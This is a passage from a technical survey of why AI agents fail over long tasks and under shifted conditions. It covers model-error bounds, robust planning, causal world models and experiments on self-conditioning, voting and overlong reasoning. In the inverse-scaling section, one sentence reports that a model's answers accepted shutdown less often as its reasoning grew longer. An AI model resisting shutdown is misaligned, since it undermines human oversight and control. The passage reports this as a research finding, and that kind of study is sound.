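Take m = 1%. With γ = 0.9, the most a policy can earn is 10, and the bound on the error is 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the most it can earn is 100 and the bound is 99, so a model that is good enough for ten steps has almost no guarantee for a hundred. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof exaggerates, because it lets the model misplace the same probability again at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their corrected bound is

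1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − m))

which gives 0.83 for the short horizon and about 50 for the long one. No proof can improve on it. An agent reaches this bound if its model says that the shop will earn 1 every week for ever, while the changed world has a 1% chance each week of closing the shop for good.

These figures apply to evaluating a given policy. An agent that chooses its policy with a wrong model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue its own choice, so it can lose up to twice as much. Over the long horizon, even the corrected bound allows a loss of almost 100 out of 100. If the model misplaces only 0.1% of the probability, the loss is at most 18.

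Errors in the model matter only in situations the agent reaches. The version of the lemma in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) adds up errors over the states that the policy visits, and counts them only to the extent that they change the predicted value. If a supplier the shop never uses changes its prices, the resulting error does no harm. However, the model's accuracy is usually known only for situations in which someone collected data, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version with an extra term for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the one now in use. For example, a model learned from the owner's records may predict the results of her orders well but those of the agent's orders badly.

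### Planning for the worst case

An agent that has some idea of how much the world may have changed can plan for it. In a *robust* Markov decision process, each action in each state has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average return in the worst world those sets allow. Iyengar worked out the theory in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), a report that became a journal article in 2005. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed a similar method while studying how to route aircraft.

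Iyengar describes the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the transition probabilities. The main result is a worst-case form of the *Bellman equation*, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

Here P(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action a in state s, r is the reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent finds the worst case in the set for each action, then takes the action whose worst case is best. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that, like the ordinary equation, this one has exactly one solution, and an agent can find it by starting from any guess at V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly.

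Suppose the shop is low on milk and can order from the dairy or from a wholesaler, who charges 10 more. Having milk next week is worth 100 and running out is worth 40, including all later effects. In a full calculation, these two values would come from the same equation. In the records, the dairy delivered 95% of the time and the wholesaler 98%. An ordinary planner values the dairy at 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = 97 and the wholesaler at 98.8 − 10 = 88.8, so it orders from the dairy.

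After the dairy changes owners, its delivery rate could be anywhere from 70% to 98%, while the wholesaler's is between 96% and 99%. At the lowest rates, the dairy is worth 82 and the wholesaler 87.6, so the robust planner pays the extra 10 for the wholesaler.

The equation is valid only under an assumption called *rectangularity*, which *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) traces to both 2005 papers. Under this assumption, the adversary's choice for one action in one state does not limit its choices for other actions or states, or at later times. The agent can then work out the worst case separately for each state, and for the sets that Iyengar recommends, this takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without the assumption, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be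 NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

The rectangularity assumption is often false. If one lorry delivers both the milk and the bread and can make only one delivery on time, a rectangular set still has to include worlds in which both are late.

### The price of caution

Planning for the worst case can be too cautious. If the dairy is as reliable under its new owners as before, the robust planner in the example gives up 8.2 on every order. Rectangularity makes this worse in larger problems, because it allows every estimate to be at its worst at the same time. Suppose a planner relies on ten independent estimates, each with a 5% chance of being as bad as its worst case. The chance that all ten are that bad is about one in ten trillion, but the planner still prepares for it.

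One reply is to use smaller sets. If the dairy's rate could fall only to 85%, its worst case would be worth 91, and the robust planner would order from it too. Iyengar builds the sets from data, as confidence regions around the estimated probabilities. The resulting policy earns at least its worst-case value with a probability at least as high as the chance that the set contains the true probabilities, a result that Grand-Clément gives as an exercise. Shrinking the set therefore improves average performance but weakens the guarantee. That trade-off is reasonable when the only problem is a shortage of data. After an external shift, the confidence region describes the wrong uncertainty, because deliveries made under the old owners cannot show how far the rate may fall under the new ones. *Distributionally robust reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy for the worst distribution within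 some distance of the training data, has the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose the distance.

Another reply is to give up rectangularity and use sets that rule out simultaneous disasters. Grand-Clément covers several, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how much can go wrong in total. But he shows that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption that preserves the convenient properties of the worst-case equation, so less cautious sets tend to require harder computation or more complicated policies.

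A deeper problem with rectangularity is that it makes learning useless. Iyengar proves that under this assumption the agent needs to know only the current state and the time, because the adversary's past choices don't restrict its next one. Grand-Clément gives an example of how much worse an agent can do by ignoring the past when the world is unknown but fixed. In a shop version, one of two new dairies always delivers and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy that ignores the past can guarantee an average of at most five deliveries in ten weeks, by tossing a coin every week. A policy that tosses a coin once and then uses whichever dairy delivers averages 9.5. An agent that assumes rectangularity would prepare for either dairy to stop at any time, so it would have no reason to remember the first week.

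### Updating beliefs about a changed world

After taking action a and receiving observation o, an agent updates its belief b in two steps. It first predicts how the state may have changed and then reweights each possible state by how well that state explains the observation:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over the possible previous states s, and ∝ means that the agent finally scales the results to add up to 1.

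Suppose the agent assumes a 1% chance each week that the dairy moves its deliveries from Tuesday to Thursday, and knows that a dairy still delivering on Tuesdays misses 5% of them. After one Tuesday without milk, its belief that the day has changed rises from 1% to 17%, then to 81% after a second and 99% after a third. An agent that started at 10% would reach 69% after the first missed Tuesday and 98% after the second. Within three weeks the two agents would hardly differ, because a missed Tuesday is twenty times as likely if the day has changed, and a few observations that strong outweigh a poor starting belief.

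If the agent instead reads only a weekly total of deliveries, it can't distinguish a Tuesday delivery from a Thursday one. Each total is equally likely whether or not the dairy has moved, so the agent learns nothing from it about the delivery day. The agent's belief in a change still rises, by about one percentage point a week at first, because the agent allows for a new chance of change every week. This rise is the same whether or not the dairy has moved, however many totals the agent reads.

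Errors can also persist when the evidence is good but the agent's model rules out the truth. Suppose the agent assumes that the delivery day never changes. After one Tuesday delivery, it assigns zero probability to the dairy delivering on Thursdays. No later evidence can raise that probability, because each update multiplies the current value, which is zero. The agent will therefore attribute every missed Tuesday delivery to chance. Allowing a 1% chance that the day changes is enough to prevent this.

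An error can even grow. If two cartons of milk leak every week and the agent assumes that milk leaves the shelf only through sales, its stock count is off by two more cartons each week, and more till records do not help. Looking at the shelf once corrects the whole error, so whether the agent gets informative observations depends partly on what it does.

### Not knowing which world one is in

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can have this problem even when it observes everything. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. A hand-drawn map shows where the otters are, so nothing about the task is hidden. The robot can also look through the windows of the enclosures, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary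 reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would do better there by looking through the windows.

Limited training leaves many possible worlds consistent with everything the agent has experienced. When the agent starts work, it is in one of these worlds but cannot see which. The identity of the world is therefore a hidden part of the state, which turns a fully observed task into a partially observed one. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP* (a POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process). They prove that a policy's average return in this process equals its expected return in the real world, provided that the real world is a random draw from the agent's prior beliefs.

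The best policy therefore generally needs memory, because what has happened so far in a run is evidence about which world the agent is in. It may also take actions that would be wrong in every possible world if the agent knew which one it was in. If the robot knew the zoo, it would walk straight to the otters, so stopping at the windows to look is worthwhile only because it doesn't. Gathering information is unnecessary if one policy is best in all the possible worlds, but a policy that is best in most of them can still do very badly on average.

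In a second example, an agent guesses what a picture of clothing shows until it gets the answer right, and loses a point for every wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to repeat its first answer forever. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that a picture shows a shirt and 40% sure that it shows a coat. Guessing "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat" loses 0.4 points on average. The best policy without memory guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, and loses about 0.98 points on average. Always guessing "shirt" loses a point at every step forever in the 40% of cases where the picture shows a coat.

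Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method on four video games. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels and penalised them for disagreeing. On new levels, the combined policy beat a standard method in three games and matched it in the fourth. Since these policies had no memory, the test supports acting less confidently in unfamiliar situations but provides little evidence about deliberately gathering information. The new levels also came from the same generator as the training levels. After an external shift, the agent's prior may have given the real world zero probability, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

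### What an agent must know to cope with many shifts

The simulation lemma shows that an accurate enough model is sufficient for acting well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt conclude that an approximate *causal model* is necessary. A causal model predicts both which things tend to occur together and what would happen if something intervened in the world. Suppose milk sells well in weeks when there is a poster in the window. The poster may increase sales, or the owner may put it up when she expects to sell a lot, and it is generally impossible to tell which from sales records alone. The difference affects how much milk the agent should order only once someone takes the poster down.

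The theorem uses *regret*, the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. If an agent has low regret after every shift in a large class, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the reward. When the regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed model shrink in proportion to it, although the model may lack weak causal links. A second theorem is the converse: an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

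The reconstruction finds the points where the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent stocks either ice cream, which sells only on hot days, or soup, which sells only on cold ones, at the same profit. It is told that tomorrow will be made hot with probability m, and otherwise the weather will take its natural course. The best decision switches from soup to ice cream when the total chance of a hot day reaches 50%. If this happens at m = 37.5%, the natural chance of a hot day must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Repeating this with shifts in other variables recovers the rest of the model, including which variables cause which.

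If the training data don't settle a causal question, no algorithm can produce an agent that is robust to all these shifts, however much data of the same kind it receives. Another ten years of sales records might not show how the poster affects sales, but taking it down in a few randomly chosen weeks probably would.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot see. Agents that cope with fewer shifts may need only part of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This does not weaken the conclusion, since an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much. A more serious restriction is that the agent makes a single decision that does not affect the environment. This is true of a bet on the weather, but in the shop, today's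 order changes tomorrow's stock. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, provides that extension.

### Long goals and world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that change their environment over many steps. They prove that an agent that reliably achieves long sequences of goals must have learned the equivalent of a model of its environment, whatever its design. The result bears on an old dispute. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can behave intelligently without an internal model, by continually observing the world and reacting to it, because the world is its own best model.

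Suppose that for every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine each transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 50% and δ = 10%, the error is at most about 10 percentage points for n = 51 and about 3 for n = 501. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as making at most twenty on-time deliveries in fifty attempts or making more than twenty. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, so varying the threshold of twenty and finding where the agent's choice switches gives an estimate of the probability of an on-time delivery.

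The theorem depends on the long horizon, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In a small experiment with twenty states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The models' average error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

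The theorem concerns new goals in a world whose transition probabilities stay the same, so it proves less about external shift than its title may suggest. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, because it can depend on knowing which of two simultaneous things causes the other, as with the poster and the milk. They assume that the agent sees the whole state, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to remove. The proof also requires every state to be reachable from every other, so it does not cover worlds where mistakes can be irreversible.

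The theorem also doesn't ensure that the agent estimates the probability of rare events accurately. If a shop's only freezer has a 1% chance of failing, that may be the probability that matters most to the shop. But for n = 51 and δ = 10%, the bound allows an error of about 2 percentage points, so the agent could treat the failure as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

Both theorems show that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model. This is a weaker claim than saying that the agent consults such a model when it makes decisions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can be seen as containing one implicitly.

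The theorems are perhaps most useful in reverse, for showing that an agent with a badly wrong causal model must do badly after some shift, and that one with badly wrong predictions must fail at some long goal. But they do not show which shift or goal that is, or whether the agent will ever meet it. An agent that is wrong about why the milk sells can run the shop well for years, as long as nobody changes the poster.

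## Experiments on long execution and the amount of computation

None of these proofs shows how often a real model makes a mistake at each step, or whether that rate changes during a run. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured both with a task that is hard only because it is long. The model gets a dictionary that pairs a hundred common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct answers are 88, then 57. The words arrive in order, so the model doesn't have to plan, and the dictionary stays in its context, so it needs no outside knowledge.

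Sinha and colleagues first tested two families of openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would fail that often only if it were right on at most about 95.5% of turns, which is clearly below Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first turn.

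Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline comes from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. Models could look up numbers, or add two numbers, almost perfectly over long runs, so the basic operations do not explain the decline either. Accuracy declined slowly when models were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

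### Separating length from errors

As a run gets longer, the context grows and contains more of the model's own mistakes. Either could explain the decline in accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is correct, the longer context caused the drop. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors caused the further drop, because the context length stays the same.

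With a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, but the drop was smaller in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Even these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same origin as a language model's ability to learn a task from a few worked examples in a prompt. The model learns to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of wrong totals works like a set of examples of how to get totals wrong. Larger models are better at using their context, so they lose track less often, but they may also pick up the pattern of errors more readily. This explanation fits the results, although the experiment did not look inside the models to test it.

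Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on "thinking" in the Qwen3 models. Thinking models have learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues read, the models did not refer to their earlier totals. They could ignore those totals because all the words were still in the context and a model can add them up again from the beginning. An agent that ordered sixty cartons of milk yesterday can't ignore that order in the same way, because the order has changed the situation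 it has to deal with today.

Weaker remedies had mixed results. Telling models to recheck their previous total before each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled its context and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. The instruction had almost no effect on the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Step-by-step reasoning did not prevent self-conditioning in the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in such reasoning. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a lot, but only because the last total contains everything the model needs to continue.

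### Does thinking cure self-conditioning?

Later experiments suggest that the cure depends on the task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 thinking models problems with one or two wrong solutions each, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The problems came from mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, and were hard enough that good models solved them only some of the time. With one wrong solution in its context, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. GPT-5 was much less affected. Across four sets of competition problems, the change in its accuracy ranged from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of six. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so some of this may be noise.

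The same family of models was immune in one experiment and vulnerable in the other. The most likely reason is that a thinking model can ignore old totals when each turn brings a new word, but cannot ignore a failed attempt at the problem it has to solve, especially when it is prompted to examine that attempt. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where the solver combines four numbers to make 24, the new solutions still resembled the wrong one in structure. An agent trying to repair failed code is in a situation more like this one than like the running-total experiment.

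In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a sequence of 400 simple bookkeeping records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, add two numbers and report whether it had seen the record's code before. In 20 runs, the count was never wrong. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but the additions were about as accurate as before.

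Serval then changed the count in the model's own history so that it was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the error was still there 16 to 20 records later. When each message included a reminder of the true count, the model corrected itself within two records in every run. This problem differs from self-conditioning. By the standard of Sinha and colleagues, a count that is 10 too high and rises by one each time is correct at every turn. An agent can therefore stop making new mistakes and still be wrong until something outside its own record supplies the true value.

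It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in tasks where an agent acts on its surroundings. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that something like it occurred in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The figures were 33% for a simulated online shop and 20% for a set of research questions. These judgments can't show whether the agents would have succeeded without the earlier errors. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested this in ALFWorld by inserting failed actions and the resulting error messages into the history. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral turns of the same length did, a much smaller effect than the 48% figure might suggest. One reason may be that the agent gets an error message when an action fails in ALFWorld, but gets no such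 signal in the running-total task.

A mistake in the context may even be useful if the context also shows how the agent fixed it. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. This doesn't prove that they learned from the first recovery, because an agent that is good at fixing a certain kind of error will tend to fix it both times.

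Clearing the context does not remove an error that the agent has also saved elsewhere. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced errors through models that keep a long-term memory between turns. Correcting the stored memory worked better than correcting only the later questions and feedback that the error had affected, and correcting both removed nearly all of the error's influence.

### How far one answer can go

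Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time, could not get beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, compared with one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The developers of all these models have since released newer ones, so the ranking is out of date, but the difference that written reasoning made is more likely to last.

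Reasoning helps here because the model can write down a partial total and use it to compute the next. In principle, a model could learn to add a long list without writing down partial totals, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter and it could add them in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, which are generally harder to compute in parallel. No model could reliably multiply even two of them without reasoning, which again helped a great deal.

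### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used computation differently in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

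The MAKER system makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call contains a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. No call includes the rest of the history, so old mistakes can't influence the model through its context. This is an extreme version of deleting old turns, and both work because the current position contains everything that matters.

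MAKER also discards any response that is too long or has the wrong format, on the theory that these are signs of confusion. It then samples answers to the same step until one has k more votes than any other.

The chance that this vote picks the right answer has a simple derivation. Suppose each sample is right with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins after w votes for the wrong one, it has received w + k votes, and any particular order of these votes has probability

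p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k)

The first probability is (p / (1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. Since each winning sequence for the right answer has exactly one such mirror image, the same ratio holds for the total chances of winning. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability

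1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 99%, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/99. For k = 3, the chance of a wrong decision at each step is about one in 970,000, so a run of 1,048,575 steps has about a 34% chance of containing no errors. For k = 4, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in 96 million per step, and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time. The average number of samples per step is roughly k/(2p − 1), so increasing k from 3 to 4 raises it from 3.1 to 4.1, which is about a third more computation.

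The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as in the earlier proof about majority voting. Stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead also saves samples. For a thousand steps at 75% accuracy, it takes about 22 samples per step on average, compared with 93 in the proof, though part of the difference is due to the proof's cautious bound.

The amount of computation depends heavily on p. For a 90% chance of completing the million steps, a model that is right 90% of the time needs k = 8 and about ten samples per step, while one that is right 60% of the time needs k = 40 and about 200 samples. If the model is right less than 50% of the time and there is a single competing answer, voting makes the result worse. Splitting the task into single steps also reduces computation. If each call had to produce a thousand moves, at 99% accuracy per move, hardly any two samples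 would agree, and each move would take over 20,000 times as much computation for the same k.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap, non-reasoning model. They set k to 3 because the model's measured error rate per step was well below 1%. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

### Are the errors independent?

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors in repeated samples of the same step are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this before the full run by sampling 10,000 random steps twice. No step was wrong both times. At an error rate of around one in a thousand, each set of samples would contain about ten errors, so if most errors had come from particular steps, some of those steps should have been wrong twice.

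If every step in the full run had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. This happened much more often when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such responses removed many of the shared errors, though it barely changed the average error rate. Even then, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

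A single difficult step can ruin the whole run. Suppose a model is nearly perfect everywhere except at one step, where it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer then wins that step 77% of the time with k = 3 and 84% of the time with k = 4. This wouldn't show in the average accuracy over a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that they don't all share the cause of the mistake, but this wouldn't help if the input itself were wrong.

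Sinha and colleagues had tried voting on the running total and gained little. They drew several immediate answers per turn from Gemma 3 12B and took the most common one, using about as many tokens in total as a single answer with written reasoning. In one version, each turn brought two words, which the models they tested could hardly handle without reasoning. If, for example, the right answer comes up 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 15%, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In another version, each turn brought a single word, so the right answer should have been common at first. But all the samples were based on the same history, including its earlier mistakes, which probably made them err together. Meyerson and colleagues, by contrast, used steps that the model could nearly always do, and they kept old mistakes out of the context.

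Voting can also work within a longer transcript. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a language model compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that depended on one another. It used voting to make individual arithmetic operations reliable while the transcript of the run kept growing.

Cheng and colleagues compared voting with another common use of computation, having a model repeatedly revise its own answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose steadily as they took the majority answer from more independent attempts, which did not carry over one another's mistakes. Accuracy fell with more rounds of revision.

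### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

More reasoning does not always go with better results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail in a consistent way or at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

When a model attempts the same task many times, bias is the error of its average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Suppose the shop needs ten cartons of milk. An agent that always orders twelve has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. An agent that orders eight or twelve with equal probability has no bias and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

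Hägele and colleagues sampled most tasks at least 30 times, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions and software repairs. Error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer and for repairs that took more actions. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were still less consistent.

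Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. For example, if squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%. The results therefore don't show that variance itself always grows with the length of reasoning, let alone that total error does.

These results also do not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. An odd turn early in an attempt may both lengthen it and lead to an unusual answer. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is better evidence about the effect of computation than the comparison of long and short attempts, because the experimenters chose the budget.

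Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they note that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias may remain after greater capability has removed most other errors. Their measurements require a known right answer, so they provide little evidence about the goals a model might have in open-ended work.

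Separating bias from variance helps explain what voting can do. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. They add that an agent usually can't average over whole runs, because it can't reset the world and try again. But it can sample several possible orders before sending one, which is how MAKER uses voting.

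### Tasks on which more reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model only has to count an apple and an orange, but the prompt also contains irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the reasoning got longer. With irrelevant computer code instead of mathematics, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 got better with more reasoning. In their reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

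In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Including examples of a few students with their grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a certain amount. In the natural version, they took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate in the natural version for all three models they examined most closely, but the controlled results were mixed. As in the work of Hägele and colleagues, a naturally longer answer may be a sign that the model was already having difficulty. The drop in accuracy on the fruit task is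 stronger evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, because it also appeared in the controlled version.

These tasks don't show how common the problem is, since Gema and colleagues built most of them to expose it. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate with longer reasoning. But in one set of questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning got longer, while o3's rose slightly. A test that allows only short reasoning may therefore misrepresent how a model responds when it reasons for longer.

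### Thinking instead of looking

For agents, the drawback of reasoning also depends on what they could have done instead. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied about 4,000 runs in which 19 models tried to repair software. It defines overthinking as relying on imagined results when the agent could get real ones. Some agents kept planning without acting, some issued several dependent actions without waiting to see whether the first had worked, and some gave up or declared the task finished without checking.

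A language model scored each run from 0 to 10 for overthinking without being told whether the repair had succeeded. Models with higher average scores solved fewer problems. The scores agreed well with those of four experts, although the comparison covered only 20 runs. A run may also get a high score because it is going badly, so the correlation doesn't show whether overthinking causes failure.

The most informative comparison is between two reasoning settings of OpenAI's o1. With high reasoning effort, it solved 29.1% of the problems and had an average overthinking score of 2.4. With low effort, it solved 21.0% and scored 2.8, so more reasoning went with slightly less overthinking by this measure. Allowing o1 to use tools through a built-in interface, rather than by writing commands as text, raised its success from 29.1% to 47.7% and lowered its overthinking score to 1.1. Both changes were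 larger than those seen with more reasoning effort. Cuadron and colleagues caution that the interface may not explain all of the gain, because it helped o1 much less on another test of tool use.

The score also helped choose between attempts. Running o1 twice with low effort and keeping the attempt with less overthinking solved 27.3% of the problems for $800, compared with 29.1% for $1,400 with high effort. Three attempts solved 30.3% for $1,200. Choosing attempts this way would work even if overthinking only predicted failure, so the result doesn't show that overthinking causes it.

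### Which computation helps

The experiments support using computation where it can remove errors. When one result depends on another, writing out the intermediate results is far better than guessing the final answer many times. When a model usually gets a step right, voting over independent samples can make that step extremely reliable, if the input is correct. Repeated revision is riskier because the model's failed attempts remain in its input.

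Longer tasks can also require more actions. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on long web tasks, and its score on the hard ones rose from 44.5% at 100 steps to 76.5% at 200. The extra steps did not help every run. In one, the agent had to plan a birthday weekend in New York, but it spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices and looking for baseball games, and used up its 200 steps without writing the plan.

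In other tests, models that used more computation did not score much higher. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long office and computer tasks, GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the available partial credit with about 37,000 tokens, while Claude Opus 4.7 earned 48.9% with about 150,000. The Claude models were better at turning partial progress into finished tasks. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many turns, the model that took the most steps was not the most accurate. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show what one model would have gained from a larger budget, but they do show that the number of steps or tokens is a poor measure of how well an agent is working.

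### What the synthetic tasks leave out

Researchers can measure errors exactly on the running total and the Towers of Hanoi because these tasks remove most of what makes agents' work difficult. The model has a correct plan from the start, and each step has one right answer. MAKER's agents also receive the complete state of the puzzle in every prompt. As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, a short computer program could solve the puzzle, and it is still unclear which important tasks people can divide into steps this small.

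These tasks are harsher than ordinary work in that a single error counts as failure. Sinha and colleagues note that their measure of task accuracy gives no credit for correcting a mistake. An agent with the same error rate might do much better in work where it can correct its mistakes, but it would have to notice them first, and neither experiment tests whether it would.

The experiments also include no external changes. The number for "alarm" is 88 throughout the run, and the disks stay where the last move put them. If someone changed a dictionary entry without telling the model, or moved a disk between two calls, a thousand votes based on the old information would all be wrong. In OSWorld 2.0, where agents have to keep track of information across several programs, failures were concentrated in tasks that depend on something the agent cannot currently see.

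## Experiments on when to think, act and check

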